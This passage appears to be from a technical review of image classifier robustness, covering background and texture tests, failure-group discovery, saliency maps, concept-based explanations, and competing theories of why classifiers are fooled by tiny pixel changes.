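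Backgrounds strongly affected accuracy, which was on average five times lower on a grey pier than in a factory yard. When the team placed a coffee mug in 408 settings, the classifier did best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities. If it had relied on familiar surroundings, it should have done best where people normally keep mugs. The number of edges in the background explained this better, since the classifier made more mistakes in front of busy backgrounds. Texture mattered even more. When the team covered objects in animal skins, accuracy on pictures that the classifier had previously got right fell by 90% to 95%.

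The mug example also shows how a tester can trace a failure to its cause. Accuracy dropped when the inside of the mug was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so the team suspected that the classifier was relying on the coffee. From each viewpoint, they rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The predicted label stayed the same for all mixtures at only 20.7% of viewpoints, and "coffee mug" was most likely when the mug contained coffee. This is good evidence that the liquid affects the prediction. However, the classifier recognised this 3D mug only 13.4% of the time on a plain white background, compared with 42% for ImageNet's mugs, so the effect may be different for real mugs.

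To test whether such results hold outside the simulation, the team recreated renderings in a real room and photographed them. For each object, they chose five renderings that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Agreement would have been 50% if the two results were unrelated. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, whose surfaces are hard to simulate.

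In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) extend this approach to 2,618 3D models from 560 ImageNet classes. They can vary nine factors that describe the camera, the light and the background's colour. To test 20 classifiers on 100 of the classes, they rendered 5,000 random scenes per object and fitted a regression that predicts the margin from the nine factors. The size of each coefficient shows how strongly the margin depends on that factor.

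Two of the classifiers, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, are close to a real example of models A and B. Their accuracy matches on both ImageNet and the rendered scenes, but they respond very differently to light brightness and background saturation. All 20 models also share a weakness, since camera distance and height were among the three strongest factors for each.

That result depends partly on the range of distances tested. The farthest camera position is eight times as far away as the nearest, so the object covers roughly a sixty-fourth as much of the picture. A narrower range would have made distance look less important. Galella and colleagues present MAPS as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as a measure of how robust they will be in use.

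Image generators offer an easier way to change one thing in a picture. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes 33,000 pictures in which an image-editing model placed objects against 20 types of background, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24% on average. It barely fell for some classes, but dropped by more than 50% for three. Part of the drop may not be due to the background, because an editing model may also alter the object or leave artefacts around it. A renderer does not have this problem, although its pictures may look less like photographs.

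### Finding failing groups automatically

All these tests need somebody to decide in advance which factors to vary. *Slice discovery* tries to avoid this. A program searches the images a model got right and wrong for groups that have something in common and a high error rate. A person then looks at each group and describes it.

Early methods for finding what a model gets wrong grouped images with similar embeddings. *FailureAtlas* (2025) notes that these groups were often incoherent and hard to interpret, and that newer methods first tag each image with attributes and then group by tag. OODSelect's selections were also hard to describe, though they were consistent.

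Even when a group of failures shares an obvious feature, that feature may not make the model more likely to fail. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 photographs of stop signs, 200 of which show snow. It misses 20 of the snowy signs and 80 of the others, which is 10% in both cases. If a program puts the 20 snowy failures into one group, a person looking at that group would probably conclude that snow makes the model fail. To find the mistake, they would have to look at the snowy signs that the model recognised.

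*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people draw correct conclusions from such groups. The researchers ran two leading methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, on the errors of an object detector and showed the groups to 15 people, who wrote down where they thought the detector failed. The researchers then searched for new images that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was far enough below its accuracy on the whole class.

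People wrote correct descriptions more often with either method than with a random sample of errors. But the number of images in a group that matched a person's description did not predict whether the description was correct, just as in the snow example. Different people also often described the same group differently. The study was small, and the team checked each description by comparing at most 40 matching images with 100 from the class. Near 50% accuracy, random samples of these sizes give a margin of error of about 18 points for the difference, so the team could have misjudged some descriptions.

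*GH-ESD* (2025) builds this check into its method. It uses a language model and evidence from the images to propose reasons for failure, finds matching cases with a vision-language model, and tests statistically whether errors follow the proposed pattern. The method is for programs that locate or outline objects, where failures often depend on how objects relate to each other.

### Saliency maps

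Many people start with a *saliency map* to find out which evidence a model used. This is a heat map that scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the answer. The simplest version uses the gradient of one class's score. In the two-input network from the section on certificates, the margin near the input (0.6, 0.4) was −x1 + 3·x2 − 0.1. Its gradient is −1 for x1 and 3 for x2, so the map would mark x2 as three times as important as x1.

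The bright area can cover the dog even if the model didn't recognise the dog for good reasons. Leclerc and colleagues cite several early studies which found that such explanations can be fragile or misleading about a model's general behaviour. A map may merely trace the outlines in the picture, which would look sensible whatever the model had learned. A simple check is to replace the model's weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned.

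Maps can also fail to distinguish between classes. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, used photographs showing both a cat and a dog to compare the evidence that various methods gave for each label. Many methods produced almost the same map for "cat" as for "dog", so those maps cannot explain why the model chose one label over the other.

An attacker can change a map without changing the model's answer. Kim and colleagues repeated an earlier attack of this kind on 100 pairs of ImageNet pictures. The attack searches for a small change to one picture that makes its map resemble the other picture's map, while a second term in the loss keeps the model's logits nearly the same. No colour value could change by more than 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. In one case, the maps from competing methods no longer showed the evidence for a goldfish, although the model's output had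 barely changed.

Their own method, SRD, resisted the attack best, but they tested it without the weighting that makes its maps specific to a class, so the complete method may be easier to manipulate. Because an altered picture can change the map, an auditor cannot rely on maps of pictures that somebody else supplied. A changed map does not prove that the original one was wrong, though, because the altered picture is a different input.

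Even an accurate map shows only which part of the picture mattered. If it highlights the dog, the model may have used the dog's shape, its fur or its colour.

### Following concepts through the network

*Concept-based* methods try to fill this gap by describing the network's internal activity in terms people understand, such as "striped" or "round head". Kim and colleagues build an *interlayer concept graph*. At each layer, they collect the lists of numbers that the network computes for small parts of many images, and group similar lists together. The centre of each group is a concept, which can be named from the image regions nearest to it. They then estimate how much each concept in one layer contributes to each concept in a later one.

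In one of their examples, a single-step attack caused the model to classify a photograph of a border collie as a "sea slug". According to the graph, the attack reused a strong "black-white stripe" concept, which normally came from the dog's fur, and added a weak "sea-slug wrinkle" concept. Together they produced a "sea slug" concept in a higher layer, which outweighed the evidence for a border collie.

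To test the links in their graphs, the team removed concepts from one layer in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly a concept in the next chosen layer faded. They also added concepts back in the same order. Across 100 images, the concepts that the best version of the method ranked highest had the largest effects, so the links have some experimental support.

The sea slug explanation is less certain because it concerns one picture, and the test measured effects on later concepts, not on the final label. Also, in the layers for which the paper reports this, the part of the activity that the concepts could not reproduce was 37% to 69% as large as the original activity. If some of the attack worked through that part, the graph would not show it.

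### Testing rules instead of labels

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose using concepts in the robustness test itself. Their example is the rule that anything red and octagonal is a stop sign. An ordinary attack succeeds if it changes the label from "stop sign" to something else, but an attack on the rule must also leave the network still detecting red and an octagon.

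A related rule, that anything not octagonal is not a stop sign, can reveal a failure that robust accuracy misses. An attack might leave the label "stop sign" unchanged but prevent the network from detecting an octagon. An ordinary test would count this image as robust, even though predicting a stop sign without detecting an octagon breaks the rule.

To detect the concepts, the tester attaches a small linear classifier for each one to a hidden layer and trains it on labelled examples, without changing the rest of the network. The attack also needs a number to increase. One option is to multiply the scores for the conditions that break the first rule. If the network's scores are 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.1 for stop sign, the product is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.65. This product has a gradient, so standard attacks such as PGD can be used to increase it.

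Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that, for rules like the first one, the outputs that count as a successful attack are a subset of those that count in an ordinary attack. They expect such attacks to be especially useful for training, but their paper is a proposal without experiments. In practice, an attack may fool the added concept classifier instead of the network. Even if that classifier can detect an octagon from a hidden layer, the network may not use that information to recognise stop signs.

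### Models that classify through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* avoids the last problem by design. It scores the image on many named concepts and then calculates the label from those scores alone, so the concepts determine the answer. Two studies from 2026 examined what happens to them when the image changes.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, applied ten types of corruption to images from ImageNet and from CUB, a dataset of images of 200 bird species. They tested three models that calculate concept scores from a CLIP embedding, with between 2,048 and 4,589 scores on ImageNet. The table shows averages at the highest severity, with the range across the three models.

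| | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 70–75% | 75–78% |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 27–35% | 16–29% |
| Similarity of the embeddings, clean and corrupted | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Images whose top concept changed | 82–91% | 89–100% |

The similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The embeddings kept much of their direction, but the order of the concepts changed almost completely. On average, fewer than two of the five highest-scoring concepts stayed among the top five.

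Part of the reason, in one of the models, is that it computes nearly equal concept scores and then divides each by its usual variation, which is tiny. In a picture of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's score only from 0.00066 to 0.00058. After the division, the drop was from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model's answer changed to "American egret". A monitor that checked only the overall size of the scores would have detected almost no change.

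These results do not show that the explanations are false, because most of the answers at this severity were wrong and a scrambled list of concepts may accurately describe how the model reached a wrong answer. The danger is that a user may trust the list because its concepts are readable.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared a concept bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier on artificial images. Their image generator has its own set of concepts, so they could add noise to its internal code and count how many of these concepts flipped between present and absent. They ran the comparison on CUB and on RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes. These are the results for the strongest noise:

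| | Concepts that flipped | Label changed, ordinary classifier | Label changed, concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL-10 | 8.36 of 18 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| CUB | 4.10 of 15 | 92.6% | 93.2% |

Nearly half the concepts flipped on RIVAL-10 but the label almost never changed, whereas on CUB a smaller share flipped and the label nearly always changed. The number of flipped concepts is therefore a poor predictor of label changes. The bottleneck gave no clear protection on either dataset.

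The flipped concepts in the RIVAL-10 row belong to the image generator, not to the bottleneck model, so the row does not prove that a model can keep its answer while its explanation changes. The bottleneck model's concept scores did shift as the noise increased, but the study does not report how many flipped. The study also uses as its reference the label on which both classifiers first agreed, so it measures stability rather than correctness. If the noise did change half of an object's attributes, keeping the label might be the kind of mistake that excessively invariant models make.

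### What would show that an explanation is right?

An explanation of a failure is a claim about its cause, so it should predict what happens when someone changes that cause. The sea slug explanation predicts that removing the "sea-slug wrinkle" concept from the network's internal activity on the attacked picture will bring back the label "border collie", and that adding it to clean pictures of collies will make "sea slug" more likely. Removing an equally strong but unrelated concept should have much less effect. If any large change to the network restored the right label, the result would be weak evidence that wrinkles caused the error. The predictions would also have to hold for many attacked pictures, chosen before anyone had seen their graphs.

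The corruption study of concept bottlenecks includes a control of this kind. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues suspected that the least stable concepts caused part of the accuracy loss, so they removed them and retrained the final layer. At medium severity, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen concepts never helped, so the gain came from removing the unstable concepts and not from having fewer concepts. The small gain on ImageNet suggests that unstable concepts explain only a little of the accuracy lost there.

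Even when testers cannot change the cause directly, they can test an explanation by using it to predict errors on new images. Johnson and colleagues checked their participants' descriptions this way, and a tester could also check a claim based on a saliency map. If a map suggests that a model recognises cows by the grass, the model should do worse on cows without grass than on equally clear pictures of cows in a field.

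Researchers need models with known faults to test an explanation tool. Johnson and colleagues point out that tests based on existing labels can only check whether a tool finds faults that somebody has already labelled. Planting a fault is more flexible. For example, a researcher could train a model on pictures in which a small yellow sticker always appears with one class, confirm that adding the sticker changes the model's answers, and then ask people who don't know about the sticker to find the problem. Some participants should have the tool and others only a random sample of errors. They should also examine models without a planted fault, because a tool that leads people to a convincing explanation for every model would otherwise look successful. A sticker may be much easier to find than a natural shortcut, so success on planted faults is a minimum requirement.

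## Why are image classifiers vulnerable to tiny changes?

A concept graph may explain why a classifier labelled one picture of a border collie a "sea slug", but not why almost every picture can be misclassified after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed several causes but have not agreed on one, so a robustness score measures the vulnerability without identifying its cause. If the score rises after a change in training, it is hard to tell whether the weakness is gone or whether a different attack or a larger change to the image would still expose it.

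### Many small changes add up

Early guesses blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change every value by at most ε does the most damage by raising the values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, each by the full ε. With n values and an average weight of size m, the score then changes by

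ε · m · n.

The largest change to any single value stays at ε however big the image is, but the effect on the score grows with n. The table assumes that every weight has a size of 0.01 and that each value changes by one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Picture | Values | Change in score, chosen signs | Typical change, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
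| 224-by-224 colour photograph | 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 |

The effects of random changes to an image's pixels mostly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of n, the number of input values. This explains why networks can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail on a tiny change chosen to mislead them.

Linear models have adversarial examples. A linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of them after an attack with a budget of 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues also found signs of linear behaviour in deep networks. They made adversarial digits against a deep network and tested them on two simpler models, a linear classifier and a model that responds only to inputs close to stored patterns. When both the deep network and the simpler model were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the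 deep network 84.6% of the time, and the other model did so 54.3% of the time.

One theory is that image classifiers are vulnerable because they behave linearly. A ReLU network is made of many linear pieces, and the strict version of the theory assumes that a clean image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that the two images lay on different pieces. The path from the clean image to the adversarial one also crossed more pieces than paths in random directions did. This rules out the strict version but not a looser one, in which the score for the wrong class keeps rising from piece to piece.

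The larger problem is that real differences between classes also add up across pixels, so high dimension alone doesn't make a classifier fragile. If two classes differed by 0.1 at every pixel, in the direction of the weights, their scores would differ by about 25 times as much as this attacker could change them, whatever the image size. To be fragile, the classifier must also rely on differences that are very small at each pixel.

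### Patterns too faint to see

Tiny differences in pixel brightness can be highly informative when combined. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and each of 1,000 pixels has a brightness of 0.01·y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single pixel is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.02 against the label usually reverses that sign, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%.

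Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary image collections are full of such patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero, and *robustly* useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Average brightness in the example is useful but *non-robust*. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears and tails over patterns that nobody can see.

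In their main experiment, they took a photograph of, say, a dog and altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled the picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They did this to a whole training set, trained a new network on the altered set in the ordinary way, and tested that network on unaltered, correctly labelled images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
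|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes.) If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network in the last row scored 43.7%, so the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

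In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the faint patterns. They started from unrelated images and adjusted each one until an adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as a chosen training image. Ordinary training on the resulting images produced a fairly robust classifier. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. This counts against linearity as a sufficient explanation, because the same kind of network, trained in the same way, was fragile or fairly robust depending on the training images.

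According to the theory, an attack on one network often fools another because both have learned the same patterns from similar data. In a test with five network designs, attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned best from the relabelled pictures.

This explanation does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed attacks that do not transfer to other networks and that a new network cannot learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the seemingly alien patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

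### Too many features for the space

The third explanation concerns how a network stores features. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a network's activations, so a layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. In *superposition*, the network stores more features than that by using directions that overlap slightly. This works as long as few features are present at once, because the overlaps then cause only small errors.

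Suppose a "wheel" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. An ordinary picture fully activates two of those others, which adds a false 0.2 to the wheel reading. The network can learn to subtract 0.3 and treat anything below zero as no wheel. An attacker who activates all 50 by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, which is more than the network subtracts, so it detects a wheel that isn't there. Small contributions add up much as they do in the linear theory, but they come from features instead of pixels.

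*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work. Their toy model squeezes 100 input features through 20 hidden units and tries to recover them:

h = Wx, then x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the squared difference between x' and x. Each feature the model learns has a column of weights with a length of about 1. The sum of all the squared weights, divided by 20, therefore gives the number of features per hidden unit, and a value above 1 means superposition.

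Researchers varied the amount of superposition by training 30 models on data with different feature frequencies, from features that were always present to features present 10% of the time. Rarer features interfere with each other less often, so the model represents more of them. An attack then changed each input by up to 10% of the average input length to try to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the model arranged its features in opposite pairs. With a second attack, calculated from the models' weights, the correlation between vulnerability and superposition was about 0.99.

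Changing how often features appear also changes the data, which could have affected the result. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the models with more superposition look safer than they are. They also ran the experiment in reverse, training new models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These models stored fewer features than ordinary models trained on the same data. In the pair they examined closely, average interference was about half as large in the robust model.

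Some robust models resisted attacks better than expected from their level of superposition, so how the features overlap seems to matter as well as how many there are. The toy model only copies its input, so an "adversarial example" here causes it to reconstruct a list of numbers badly, not to assign a wrong label.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a proxy for how much the features overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation pattern from a few entries. If many features overlap, a few entries should rebuild the pattern less well. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The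 more robust networks had lower reconstruction errors when the autoencoders were allowed 8, 16 or 32 entries.

Gorton and Lewis could think of no other reason for this result, but the work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests one. A network that ignores faint patterns has less to represent, so its activity should be easier to rebuild even if overlap did not cause the fragility.

They also counted active dictionary entries. In the last layer they examined, an ordinary picture activated 126 entries on average and a PGD-attacked picture activated 351, as expected from interference. A single-step attack raised the count only to 128. The comparison didn't include pictures with random noise, so some of the increase under PGD could occur with any unusual input.

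Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that the main limit of this evidence is that they have no way to change superposition in a real network, so they cannot test whether reducing it would make the network harder to fool. For real classifiers, they show only that robustness training changes the proxy for superposition.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) intervened on one layer. The last layer of a classifier holds one direction per class and scores each class by how closely the image's activations match its direction. If there are more classes than dimensions, the directions must overlap.

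One experiment used an artificial task in which the right answer is the class with the most evidence, so the true label could be recomputed after every attack. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the true label. Attacks succeeded when the network had fewer dimensions than classes. They also transferred between separately trained networks 5% of the time when the networks arranged their classes differently, and 98% of the time when the data made the arrangements the same.

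The team also reports that PGD's changes closely match the best attack calculated from the overlaps, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 out of 1. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the network is linear, so the gradient that PGD follows has almost the same formula as the calculated attack.

Researchers trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer before the last one. An attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised it for "ship". They compared such side effects with predictions based on the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

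These correlations describe the shape of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. Ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10 have far more than ten dimensions before the last layer and still score 0% on RobustBench, so overlap between class directions can't fully explain their vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

### Does robustness training always reduce superposition?

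If superposition were the main cause, robust networks should have less of it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that this is not always so. They also use a sparse autoencoder, and calculate the share p of total activity that belongs to each dictionary entry. The number of *effective features* is

F = e^H, where H = −Σ p · log p.

F is 4 when four entries are equally active, and about 1.2 when one accounts for 97% of the activity and the other three for 1% each. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the level of superposition.

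F is a proxy that counts the features a network stores. Adversarial training lowered F when the task was hard for the size of the network, but raised it when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity. The pattern held for several kinds of network, including ResNet-18, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10. Some networks therefore became more robust while storing more features, which contradicts the simple claim that more superposition means less robustness. The result doesn't rule out that harmful overlaps between features reduce robustness, because F doesn't measure how badly features interfere.

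Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that faint patterns and superposition are part of the same explanation. Elimadi used the same toy model but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. In this explanation, adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store.

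The set-up makes this outcome very likely, because a weak feature never exceeds 0.2 and the attack could change the input by roughly 1 in total, enough to erase or create any weak feature. Elimadi calls the division into strong and weak features an approximation and proposes checking the idea on real networks.

### Are neurons readable after all?

The idea of superposition became popular partly because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Several researchers argued in late 2026 that this impression was mostly wrong.

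*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata presented as a working hypothesis, rejects superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The best-known evidence for superposition in vision was a car feature in this network that seemed to be spread over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped to find it, now says that no later neuron uses that combination. Improving the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99% to 100%. Smaller versions used broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars, instead of mixing unrelated things.

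The other studies concern language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or less. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* and found that most neurons have a single dominant role, though some mix several. Neither result is much evidence of how an image classifier reacts to altered pixels.

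Cammarata's essay argues that GoogLeNet does not rely on superposition. In a well-known adversarial example from 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled this network by changing each pixel value by 0.007. If Cammarata is right, an image classifier can be easy to fool without relying on superposition.

However, a neuron that responds mainly to one feature can still respond weakly to others. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in their language model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. Weak activations therefore matter little on ordinary text, but an attack could combine many of their small effects, so having interpretable neurons does not rule out harmful interference.

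### Why robust networks are easier to read

A saliency map made from an ordinary network's gradient usually looks like noise, but after adversarial training the map tends to show recognisable parts of the object. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed that adversarial training made their network's weights more localised and easier to interpret.

A linear classifier is vulnerable because the worst allowed change lowers its margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Under such a change, using a pixel helps only if the classes differ there by enough to outweigh the loss its weight adds. Training against such changes therefore removes the weights on faint differences and keeps those on strong ones, such as the strokes of a digit.

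Ilyas and colleagues give a similar account for two classes with normally distributed features. Suppose the class averages are (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), and the features have variances of 1 and 0.01. The best ordinary classifier divides each average by its variance, so its weights are 1 and 20. Its gradient points almost entirely along the second feature, 76 degrees away from the line that joins the two averages. Robust training acts as if each variance s were

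s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4),

where λ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger. With λ = 4, the variances become 1.46 and 0.31, the weights 0.69 and 0.66, and the angle 32 degrees. The gradient now points much more nearly from one class to the other, which is the direction a person would expect to see. The price is that the classifier makes less use of its most reliable feature.

On the superposition account, robust networks are more readable because fewer features share each neuron. Since all three theories predict that robust networks are more readable, the observation does not favour any of them.

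### Tests that would separate the explanations

Each theory implies a different test. If the vulnerability comes mainly from small changes adding up, a score at one resolution may not hold at another, so the test should use images of the size expected in service. If it comes from faint patterns, the training images are as much a cause as the network. Clean accuracy then depends partly on patterns that a new camera or a compression step might erase, and a test set from the same source as the training data will not reveal this. If it comes from interference between features, testers might one day find weaknesses by examining a network's activations without attacking it, but the results of Bereska and colleagues show that a count of features cannot yet replace robust accuracy.

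The mislabelled-image experiment is consistent with both of the last two theories. Gorton and Lewis explain it by saying that the alterations activate overlapping combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn.

A better experiment would vary the network and the images separately. A team could train both the original InceptionV1 and Cammarata's readable version on ordinary photographs and on photographs stripped of faint patterns by the method of Ilyas and colleagues. It would measure the smallest change that fools each of the four networks, since accuracy under attack might be close to zero for all of them at a standard budget. Some of the attacks should use no gradients, in case the new architecture hides its gradients without being more robust.

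If superposition is the main cause, and the readable design has less superposition, that design should be clearly harder to fool with either set of images. If faint patterns are the main cause, the choice of images should matter much more than the design. If neither made much difference, the case for linearity would be stronger. Cammarata has already trained the readable networks, so attacking them alongside the original would be an easy first step.
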